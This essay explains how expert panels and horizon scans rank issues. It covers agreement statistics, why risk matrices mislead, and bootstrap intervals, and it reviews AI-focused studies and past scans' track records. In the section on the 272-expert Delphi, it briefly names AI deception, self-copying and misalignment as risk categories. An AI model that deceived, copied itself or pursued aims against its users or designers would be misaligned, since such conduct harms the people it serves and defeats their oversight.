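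The raw choices also show how much respondents disagreed about each question, which the final order does not. Respondents chose the question in twelfth place, on how changes in the American population shape attitudes to conservation, as the best of its set 450 times and the worst 405 times. They chose the question just above it as the best 420 times and the worst 207 times. The two questions have similar scores (2.9 and 3.1), but respondents disagreed much more about the one in twelfth place.

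### How far do the panellists agree?

Kendall's W measures agreement across a whole list, from 0 (none) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of judges and n is the number of items. To find S, take each item's rank sum, subtract the mean of the rank sums, square the result and add up the squares. The formula assumes that no judge ties two items, and ties require a small correction.

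In the example, the rank sums are 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 6. S is therefore (−1)² + 0² + 1² = 2. With three judges and three items, W = (12 × 2) / (9 × 24) = 24 / 216 = 0.11.

This is very weak agreement. If three people each put three trends in random order, they would agree at least this well 94% of the time. The published order would be A, B, C, but if either of the first two panellists adopted panellist 3's view, it would become C, B, A. Calling A "the panel's top trend" would be accurate but would mislead most readers. An honest report would state that two panellists favoured A and one strongly favoured C, and would include an explanation from C's supporter.

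Agreement can be far higher. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked eight code snippets over three Delphi rounds, and W rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then to 0.93. The organisers encouraged consensus but did not require it. These experts could all examine the same code, whereas members of a scanning panel have to imagine different futures from little evidence. A low W in a scan therefore doesn't mean the panel is incompetent, and a varied panel should disagree to some extent.

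Given Sackman's objection to agreement in later rounds, first-round scores give a better measure of independent agreement, and Wintle and colleagues used them to calculate W. But W covers the entire list, so a panel that agrees about 50 dull issues and disagrees about the ten best can still have a fairly high W.

### Why likelihood times impact goes wrong

Many organisations rank risks by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. They often display the result as a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The method resembles the standard calculation of expected loss, which multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. But scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they only give an order, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal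 Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", and that replacing the words with numbers doesn't make the multiplication meaningful.

The UK's National Risk Register, for example, uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is about five times the one before, so a risk that moves from band 2 to band 4 becomes roughly 25 times as likely, while its band number only doubles.

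In a hypothetical risk matrix, the five impact levels stand for losses of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. One AI failure has a 10% chance of costing $100 million. It gets 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which multiply to give 12. Another has a 0.5% chance of costing $10 billion and scores 2 × 5 = 10. The matrix ranks the first failure higher, even though its expected loss is $10 million and the second's is $50 million.

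Krisper gives an example using categories from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

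The example comes from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which remains the main critique. Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks land in the same cell. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the matrix can do worse than picking at random. This is a serious problem for AI, where a panel may well have to compare everyday errors with unlikely disasters.

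Better labels help a little. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants understood the relations between risks better when the labels rose as the real quantities did (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. But the matrices did not always work better than a short paragraph of text. A matrix may still help to prompt discussion, as long as nobody treats the products as measurements.

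Krisper would drop matrices and have experts estimate probabilities and losses as ranges. A computer can then draw thousands of values from those ranges to show how likely each size of loss is. The ranges will be very wide for an issue that rests on two papers, but at least the reader can see the uncertainty.

A simpler alternative suits panels better. The organisers define several levels of severity in concrete terms, such as numbers of deaths or dollars lost, and each expert spreads 100 points across them according to how likely each level is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 experts and five levels. The organisers can then report the chance of the worst level directly. (Combining many people's probabilities well is a problem in its own right, and forecasting tournaments have done most of the work on it.)

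Mean severity should not be published alone, because issues with the same mean can have different chances of reaching the top level. Suppose an expert gives one issue 10, 80 and 10 points on levels 2, 3 and 4, and another 30, 10, 20, 10 and 30 points on levels 1 to 5. Both have a mean of 3.0, but the expert gives the first no chance of reaching level 5 and the second a 30% chance. Averaging the level numbers also brings back the ordinal problem that the method was meant to avoid.

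### How firm is the order?

The bootstrap is one way to check whether the seventh issue on a ranked list really belongs above the eighth. The organisers draw a new panel of the same size at random from the real one, allowing some people to appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the ranking and repeat this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of an issue's ranks is its bootstrap interval.

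Three panellists give only 27 equally likely draws, so the result can be worked out exactly. By rank sum, A comes first in 20 of them (74%) and last in the other seven. Its interval therefore runs from first to last, as one should expect with a W of 0.11. B comes second every time, so its interval is a single rank. This makes B's rank look more certain than it is, because all three panellists happened to rank B second and a bootstrap can't include opinions that nobody on the panel held. The bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty about how to combine the scores. If the organisers use raw means, C comes first in 19 of the same 27 draws.

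Intervals are more informative with hundreds of respondents. Rudd and Fleishman published a range for each score. The water question's range, 5.1 to 5.5, is entirely above the second question's, 4.3 to 4.7. The next few ranges overlap heavily, and another gap separates the eighth (3.7 to 4.0) from the ninth (3.3 to 3.6). Rudd and Fleishman warn that these ranges can't prove that two questions differ in rank, but the ranges do show where the gaps are. A reader could reasonably treat the list as one clear winner, a group of seven, and then the rest.

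Grouping issues into such tiers is often less misleading than numbering them. Wintle and colleagues found little separating their top 20 issues and, like the organisers of the AI and higher education scan, grouped them by timescale instead of ranking them. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) did the same. However, grouping by timescale doesn't show readers which issues had the strongest support.

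The cut-off at 20 is also less firm than it looks. In the 2017 scan, the group merged one of the top 20 issues into another, which let in the issue ranked 21st. It then voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside the scan's subject, with an issue that had scored slightly lower. Organisers could instead report how often each issue reached the top 20 across the bootstrap draws, and group the issues by whether they did so nearly always, usually or sometimes. A planner could then still see a relevant issue that just missed the list.

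## What have expert panels and workshops ranked highest in AI?

Engineers and scientists have mostly ranked technologies by how likely they are to succeed and how much they would change people's lives. Specialists in risk and policy have ranked dangers and the laws that might reduce them. Few of these panels asked whether an item was new, so their lists are a better guide to what experts already consider important in AI than to what most people have missed.

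### Which technologies do engineers expect to succeed?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest organisation of technical professionals, occasionally publishes a list of "megatrends", changes large enough to shape many smaller trends. The newest is *2030 Technology Megatrends* (2026). According to Huxiu's *IEEE《2030技术大趋势》* (2026), a summary on a Chinese business site, 168 experts from 38 countries chose five areas: AI, energy, health, space and physical AI (robots and other machines that AI controls). They picked six technologies in each area and gave each one letter grades for success by 2030, impact on humanity, maturity and market adoption. They also estimated how many years each technology was from large-scale commercial use.

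Different technologies came first on different measures. Energy storage was the most mature of the 30 and got a B+ for its chance of success, with microgrids (small local grids that can run on their own) just behind. The experts had most confidence in technical progress in physical AI. In that field, autonomous robots that work alongside people also got a B+ and should be ready for commercial use in under two years. The experts considered human–computer interaction the closest to market, and expected people to move from typing to speech and video to communicate with AI within two or three years. Personalised medicine came first for impact on humanity.

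"Understanding life", one of the six health technologies, got a C− for likely success, the lowest grade given, and the experts thought it was 15 years from commercial use. Removing debris from orbit and farming in space also got a C−, while nuclear fusion got a C and an estimate of 13 years. Space technologies came last on every criterion and divided the experts most. "Understanding life" still ranked near the top for impact, where all six health technologies got an A− or an A/B.

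The experts came mostly from companies that build the technologies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Meta and Arm, and only six of the 168 had a government background. They acknowledged that engineers tend to believe technology will succeed, and they gave risks more weight to compensate. They also admitted that the speed of AI had drawn their attention to the near future, which put slow technologies at a disadvantage. About 300 IEEE members filled in a comparison questionnaire, and their answers suggest that the grades depend on who gives them. The members were far more optimistic than the panel about "understanding life", but marked data privacy and guardrails more than a full grade below the panel's B−.

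AI's place in the study depends partly on how the panel designed the study. In the 2024 edition, IEEE named three megatrends: artificial general intelligence, digital transformation and sustainability. The new edition has five areas, with AI as one of them and the main influence on the other four. The panel decided this when it chose the areas, before it graded anything. The change of categories also makes it hard to follow a trend from one edition to the next.

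The panel called energy a hard constraint on digital progress. The experts expect AI chips to become more efficient within two years, but they also expect operators to respond by installing more chips until data centres use all the power they are allowed. The conservationists had the same worry about optical chips. Huxiu cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024.

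Robots are an example of how a high grade can mislead. The panel expects humanoid factory robots with a sense of touch in two to five years, although it gave touch sensing only a B−. The market research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. Most were for performances, education and research, data collection or guided tours, and few went to factories.

Fox Business' *How AI could redefine healthcare by the end of the decade* led with the study's high impact grades for health, while Huxiu's coverage of the same study emphasised that health was moving slowest. Both readings are fair, since IEEE itself describes progress in health as slow and slowing because of policy, and a planner would need the grades for both impact and progress.

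Other IEEE lists are not much use as an independent check on the megatrends. For example, Dejan Milojicic chairs both the megatrends committee and the committee behind the IEEE Computer Society's prediction that AI agents will become standard in business.

### The UN and World Economic Forum lists

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) draws on 192 scientists and technologists from 11 scientific networks, who considered where science would affect the UN's work over the next 12 months and the next five years. It presents broad messages instead of a numbered ranking. Its main message on AI is that separate tools are turning into infrastructure that research, government and health services depend on. The IEEE panel reached almost the same conclusion, even though its members were mostly engineers and the UN's came from many disciplines.

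The UN's experts worried most about gaps in governance. They named slow regulation, unequal access, opaque systems, misuse of data and declining trust. These problems are familiar, and the board presents the exercise as a way to prepare rather than to predict. The list is most useful as a guide to what the UN's scientific advisers want the UN to do, including leading on global norms and fair access to scientific capacity.

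To find candidates for the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026), the research publisher Frontiers replaced the usual expert survey with three large language models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. The models proposed up to ten technologies for each of eight academic fields and 13 industries. Their instructions ruled out theoretical ideas and required every technology to be realistic.

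Frontiers gave each technology a "trendiness" score, based on how often related concepts had appeared in academic articles over ten years. The organisers used these scores and advice from the Forum's specialists to cut more than 1,200 nominations to about 80. Researchers then spent two months reviewing the parts of the list closest to their fields for novelty and potential impact, and narrowed it to 20. An advisory council of experts assessed these anonymously, discussed them in two 90-minute meetings in February 2026 and voted.

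The council also saw two other scores for each of the 20 technologies. The first, from 1 to 5, rose with the number of systemic problems the technology might address. The second rated business activity from 0 to 100, based on funding (45%), the number of active companies (30%) and recent acceleration (25%).

Only one of the ten winners listed in Global Times' *Top 10 emerging technologies for 2026 unveiled at Summer Davos forum* (2026), "world models", is mainly an AI technology. World models are AI systems that learn how an environment behaves so that they can predict what will happen in it. The other winners range from lithium extraction to personalised cancer vaccines. The organisers had removed every technology that featured in an earlier edition, so a well-known AI technology might have been ineligible, and the list doesn't show that the council thought the rest of AI unimportant.

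The method suits readers who want technologies that are about to become commercially important. It is less suited to finding early signals, because a technology that few researchers have written about gets a low trendiness score, and one without investors gets a low business score. The researchers checked for novelty only after the list had shrunk to 80. The council could add "wildcard" nominations, which may have brought back a few unusual items. The conservation panel, by contrast, counts familiarity against an issue.

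### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The most detailed ranking of AI risks so far is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of those completed the survey. The other participants came through a public form and professional networks. Almost half of all participants worked at universities, about 4% at frontier AI companies and 5% in government.

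The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw histograms of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. Participants rated only those they knew about. For each one they spread 100 points by likelihood across five levels of harm, looking ahead to late 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, of which deaths and money are the easiest to compare:

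| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

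The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
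| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only the deliberate use of AI to attack. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly fall under both. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

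The mean severities of the top five are so close that their order means very little. First and fifth place differ by 0.05 of a point. False information would have tied for first if the average expert had moved five of their 100 points for it up one level. Saeri and colleagues bootstrapped the intervals for the chance of catastrophic harm, not for mean severity. These intervals also overlap, and all five include 17.5%.

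The choice of measure matters more than the small gaps. False information is fifth by mean severity, but the experts gave at least two risks outside the top five a higher chance of catastrophe. These were AI misalignment (about 17%), in which a system pursues aims that conflict with those of its users or designers, and governance failure (about 14%). The published top five is therefore a poor guide for someone whose job is to prevent the worst outcomes.

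Each risk was also rated by people who claimed expertise in it. Of the 272 experts, 120 did so for dangerous capabilities, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, and only 34 for environmental harm. Specialists may worry more about the risks they study, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates. If this effect was stronger in some groups than in others, it could also have changed the order.

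### What does a 21% chance of catastrophe mean?

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The definition of "catastrophic" is broad and includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global loss of privacy or a lasting authoritarian takeover. The experts may have had different outcomes in mind, so the 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths.

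The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues set it at $10 billion in a pilot test, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left no level on the scale for a loss of $50 billion. They concede that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and that an authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

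Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has checked whether events these experts give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters might not be able to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They also say people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

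The experts did not estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, and the 18 figures also should not be combined to produce one. The risks are probably far from independent, since an AI race would make several of them worse at once, and some describe the same event in different words. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

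The differences between scenarios are probably more reliable than the absolute levels, because the same people judged both scenarios on the same scale. Under pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. The chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Some experts explained that the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which safety measures alone would not change.

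The experts in this comparison may have imagined quite different policies, because Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering them. A large fall could mean that a risk is easy to reduce, or only that it started high and had further to fall. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a government can't use the study to decide where to spend money.

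### Severity and "top concern"

At the end, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence campaigns with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", the breakdown of a shared understanding of facts, each had 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top risk received only about twice the share expected by chance.

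The two rankings differ most strikingly on overreliance, which means trusting or depending on AI too much. It ranked 20th by severity but eighth as a concern. One possible reason is that only specialists rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick whatever is most noticeable outside their own field. They also suggest that the severity scale may have missed something. This seems plausible to me, because a scale based on deaths, dollars and rights has no obvious place for weaker friendships or a gradual loss of skill.

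The experts agreed more about who should act. They rated the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable and gave them little responsibility. One expert objected that a manufacturer held responsible for knife crime would make only blunt knives. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale, with consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

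### A Delphi study that looked for disagreement

A policy Delphi is a variant of the Delphi method in which organisers try to draw out the full range of views on a question with no single correct answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one to study how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire in April and May 2024 and 19 answered the second in May and June. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in total. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and charities. Only two participants in the first round came from industry, and one in the second.

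The organisers let new people join halfway and did not show the panel its full first-round results. Participants therefore had less chance to influence one another than in an ordinary Delphi study, but also less chance to learn from the group.

Ojanen and colleagues found a gap between how likely and how desirable participants rated several statements. 86% wanted strong global institutions for AI governance by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely. Participants rated citizen panels on AI similarly on both measures. Almost nobody wanted AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next decade, but 81% thought it likely.

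The panel was also asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes. In the second round, 84% said it was important to give regulators enough resources to enforce the law. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before the full rules apply, came last of six options, even though the EU promotes them. Four in five participants opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that a panel with more people from industry might well have answered that question differently.

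Some of the reported consensus is weaker than it sounds. Ojanen and colleagues added the shares for neighbouring answers, so "neutral" and "unlikely" could together count as consensus. They report high agreement that governments were not about to restrict large AI models severely on safety grounds, but 46% thought such restrictions unlikely or very unlikely, and 41% were neutral.

The forced rankings are weaker still. When 21 participants ranked five aspects of AI governance, transparency and fairness came first and citizen participation last. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts put participation last because they doubted it was feasible. But the rank sums ran only from 59 to 66, and random answers would give each aspect an expected sum of 63. Kendall's W is 0.006, which indicates almost no agreement. Participants complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and the organisers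 dropped those questions from the second round.

### What do foreign policy experts expect by 2035?

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, reports a survey in which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts what they expected in 2035. The answers are therefore predictions, not a ranking of what matters most. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI. More than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

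The experts disagreed about who will be able to build the most advanced AI. About 46% expected the ability to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. The think tank attributes the split to different beliefs about whether progress will keep requiring enormous computing power or new methods will make advanced AI cheap. Few experts expected anything in between, so planners would do better to prepare for both outcomes than for an average of the two.

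The governance prediction would be hard to score because "fragmented" could describe almost any outcome short of a world government. The accident prediction is conditional on change happening, so it does not imply a 70% chance of a serious accident.

### How far do the lists agree?

Concentrated power is the most clearly recurring concern. Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth by severity and second as a top concern. In the European study, 55% of participants chose the concentration of power in AI companies as one of the main risks to democratic societies, more than chose any other risk. Almost 70% of the foreign policy experts expected the leading AI labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. The panels had different professions and answered different questions over two years, so their agreement is more impressive than a high score from any one of them. However, it does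 not prove that the concern is justified. The experts follow many of the same debates, and in the first two studies the organisers had put concentrated power on the list of options.

Views on regulation depended much more on who was asked. IEEE's engineers saw political and social conditions mostly as obstacles to technology, and recommended that governments move from regulating to enabling. The European panel ranked the danger that regulation would stifle AI innovation last of seven issues. Six of IEEE's 168 experts represented government, and two of the 22 Europeans who answered that questionnaire represented industry. Neither result is much evidence of what engineers and policymakers would conclude if they debated the question together.

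The two groups also ranked the safety of advanced AI very differently. Dangerous capabilities were at the top of the 272 experts' list, but only 23% of the European panel chose the safety and security of advanced systems among their three main risks. The European questions were about threats to democracy, which probably led more of the panel to choose disinformation and concentrated power. The European panel also answered in mid-2024, more than a year before the larger study, and AI improved a great deal in between. Separating these explanations would require asking both groups the same questions at the same time.

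## How well have past scans and technology rankings held up?

Most of the AI rankings described so far extend to 2030 or later, so nobody can check them yet. Older lists are easier to judge, and a few of the groups that made them have compared them with what happened.

### Hits, misses and lead time

Checking a scan means comparing the issues the panel named with the issues that became important in the same field over the same period. A named issue that became important is a hit, a named issue that came to nothing is a false alarm, and an important issue the panel did not name is a miss. Lead time is the time between the scan and the issue becoming widely known. A hit is of little use if the panel named the issue only a month before it reached the newspapers.

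Two ratios sum up the counts:

Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision is the share of listed issues that emerged, and recall is the share of emerged issues that were on the list. If a panel lists 15 issues and six of them emerge, its precision is 6/15, or 40%. If 24 issues that it left out also emerge, its recall is 6/30, or 20%. A panel could improve recall by listing 200 issues, though few people would read them all. It could improve precision by naming only developments already under way, but then its lead time would be close to zero.

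Hardly anyone measures recall, because there is no list of everything that became important in conservation or computing over, say, ten years. Whoever compiled one would have to decide how broad each item should be, since "AI" could count as one miss or as forty. They would also know how things turned out, and might include developments that nobody could reasonably have spotted at the time. Single misses are easy to find, but one miss shows only that recall is below 100%. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, for example, cites the introduction of biofuels in North America and Europe as the kind of sudden change that scanning should make less surprising.

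Organisers could partly measure what a scan missed by keeping a record of the candidates they vote out. The 2010 conservation scan chose 15 issues from 71 candidates. Reviewing all 71 a decade later would show which ones emerged and how many of those the panel had picked. It would also provide a baseline for judging the panel's precision. If 20 of the 71 had emerged, a random draw of 15 would include about four of them, so a panel with five hits would have done little better than chance. The review would still leave out issues that nobody proposed.

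### The first conservation scan, ten years on

In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues revisited the 15 topics from the first global conservation scan, from 2009. They wrote a short review of what had happened to each topic, scored the topics Delphi-style, and counted mentions in journals and the news before and after the scan.

Article counts are hard to dispute, but they measure attention, and a topic can become fashionable without affecting any wildlife. Scores can reflect real effects, but they depend on the judgement of people who may want the scan to have succeeded. Using both methods reduces the influence of either weakness on the result.

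Five topics had gained widespread attention and had widespread effects. They included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat, and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

The scan's precision therefore depends on what counts as a hit. If only the first five topics count, precision is 5/15, or 33%. If the six moderate ones also count, it is 11/15, or 73%. Both figures are uncertain because 15 topics is a small number. If they were a random sample of the topics such panels choose, the 33% figure would be compatible with a long-run rate of about 15% to 58%.

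Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 33% is good. A panel looking for little-known and uncertain developments should expect a fair number of false alarms, and a perfect score would suggest that it had avoided uncertain ones.

The evidence on lead time is more encouraging. In 2010, representatives of 12 conservation organisations rated the urgency of these topics. Of these representatives, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. The scan was therefore early for its intended readers, though not for the researchers whose work it drew on.

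The scientists repeated the survey in 2018. Awareness had grown most for microplastics and synthetic meat, and the organisations' involvement had grown most for microplastics and mobile sensing. Some of the new awareness may have come from the first survey, since it presented all 15 topics to the organisations. There were also only about a dozen respondents, so a few people can change a percentage a great deal.

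A scan can correctly identify a risk and still leave out what readers most need to know about it. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* looks back at a 2020 scan that, before the Covid-19 pandemic, had listed the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. The 2020 panel had not considered how such a pandemic would affect conservation, so a park manager would have learned nothing from the scan about running a park during one.

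### The IEEE Computer Society grades itself

The IEEE Computer Society, the computing branch of the engineers' organisation behind the 2030 megatrends, has published scorecards for its predictions year after year, which few panels do. A committee lists technologies around the start of the year and reviews them towards the end. According to *Technology Predictions 2025* (Abedi, Amin and colleagues, 2025), members proposed 88 predictions, then each voted for 16. Voting and some merging reduced the list to 22, which the members graded from A+ to F− for likely success, impact on humanity and market adoption. The committee grew from 12 members in 2021 to 54 in 2025.

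IEEE Computer Society (2020) gave that year's list a B−, with AI on local devices at the top and quantum computing at the bottom. EEDesignIt's *How Did IEEE do Predicting 2021?* reported the same grade for the 2021 list. IEEE Computer Society (2022) announced a grade between B and C. The grade then rose to between A and B in IEEE Computer Society (2023) and to an A in IEEE Computer Society's *Success in the Rear View* (2024).

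The rise is not good evidence that the predictions improved, because the committee changed what it was grading. The B/C for 2022 is close to the average of the 16 technologies' individual success grades, about 2.6 on the American four-point scale. Technologies that made little progress, such as NFTs (digital ownership certificates), pulled that average down. In 2023 the committee introduced what it called a more rigorous overall grading. In 2024 it justified the A by showing that 20 of its 21 new ratings differed from its January ratings by less than one standard deviation.

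That test is easier to pass than it sounds. The 2024 announcement does not define the standard deviation, but Abedi and colleagues use the term for the spread of the members' votes. Suppose the January votes on a technology average 3.0 (a B), with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average could fall to 2.3 (a C+) and the prediction would still count as successful. With 46 members, as in 2024, random differences between people would typically move the average by only about 0.8/√46, or 0.12, so a fall of 0.7 would be a large change of opinion. The test is also more lenient where members disagreed more in January.

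The larger problem is that both sets of ratings come from the same committee. If its members think in January that a technology is doing well and still think so in October, their ratings will match even if they were wrong both times. For the 2022 scorecard, the people who had made the predictions graded them individually, then settled the final ratings in discussion. The 2024 results came out on 9 October, almost three months before the year ended.

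The grades can also be generous. Delivery drones got a B/C for 2020, although the committee admitted that the wide adoption it predicted had not happened. In 2022 it gave cheap, widely available space technology a C+ for success but classed its maturity as "unsuccessful". eeNews Europe's *IEEE Computer Society's 2021 tech predictions scorecard* shows a C for election security and social media controls, which the committee also described as not successful. To its credit, the committee publishes its failures and explains them.

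An outside test would need predictions that could turn out to be false. The highest-graded prediction for 2025 was that companies would deploy new types of language models, such as small or specialised ones, which would very likely have been true in any year since 2023. A better version might state what share of large companies in a named survey would be running a small language model by 31 December. People outside the committee would then check the result without knowing the January grade.

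The test would also need a baseline, because a list can do well simply by naming technologies that are already growing. The obvious baseline is the previous year's list, unchanged. If the committee's new list does no better, the new work has added little. *Top Predictions of 2024, Tested in 2025* (Graffius, 2025) was an outside check of some of the predictions, but it covered only the top five, which should be among the safest.

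Abedi and colleagues promised a scorecard for the end of 2025. *IEEE Reveals 2026 Predictions for Top Technology Trends* (IEEE Computer Society, January 2026) presents the next set of predictions but does not mention a grade for the previous set.

### Fifty years of Japanese Delphi surveys

Japan's government has surveyed large numbers of experts roughly every five years since 1971, asking when particular technologies will arrive over about the next 30 years. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in those five surveys had at least partly come true by the end of 2009.

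Twelve expert panels made that judgement by sorting the topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. A topic counted as partially realised if only some of its contents had come true, or if it seemed to have come true from some points of view but not others. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because the exact year is often hard to establish, so the 70% is a kind of precision that does not measure timing. A technology that experts had expected to arrive in 1985 could arrive in 2005 and still count as a success.

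Another study separates the full successes from the partial ones. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the position about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
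| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes fell from 28% in the first survey to 10% in the fifth. If partial successes are included, the share was 64% in the first and 68% in the fifth, so the decline disappears. The institute attributes part of the drop in full successes to the kind of topic. Questions about whether a technology would spread through society, which are hard to judge and often end up as "partly realised", rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. The few full successes from 1992 also included more of the topics that experts had considered important.

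Some of the partial credit is very generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey as coming true more than five years early, though the panels had rated all 13 as only partially realised. They include AI that mimics the brain's thought processes and human efforts helping to bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, which experts had expected in 2016. A stricter panel could easily have marked both as failures in 2009.

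The newest check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), used better evidence. It assessed 1,596 topics, most of them from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, plus 147 from 1992 that an earlier check had found unrealised. Researchers first looked for press releases and news reports. Where these did not settle the matter, they sent experts a questionnaire, and people with experience of the surveys then made the final judgements. The share realised was again about 70%, including partial successes, a category that could still include topics that were unclearly defined but had come true to some extent.

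The experts often predicted developments too early or too late. In each of the four surveys from 1977 to 1992, they predicted that a way to prevent cancer from spreading within the body was 15 to 21 years away. Japan still did not have one in 2009, and that year's experts predicted one for 2023. In the 1997 survey, experts predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. Just after they filled in the questionnaire, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way.

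Yokoo blames the cloning error on the method. A Delphi survey reports the median answer, so a few experts who see a breakthrough coming have almost no effect on the result. Experts may also tend to assume that progress in biology takes a long time. Of the 46 life-science topics in the 1992 survey with expected dates after 2010, 29 had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where experts also expected long waits, only one or two topics in each field came true early.

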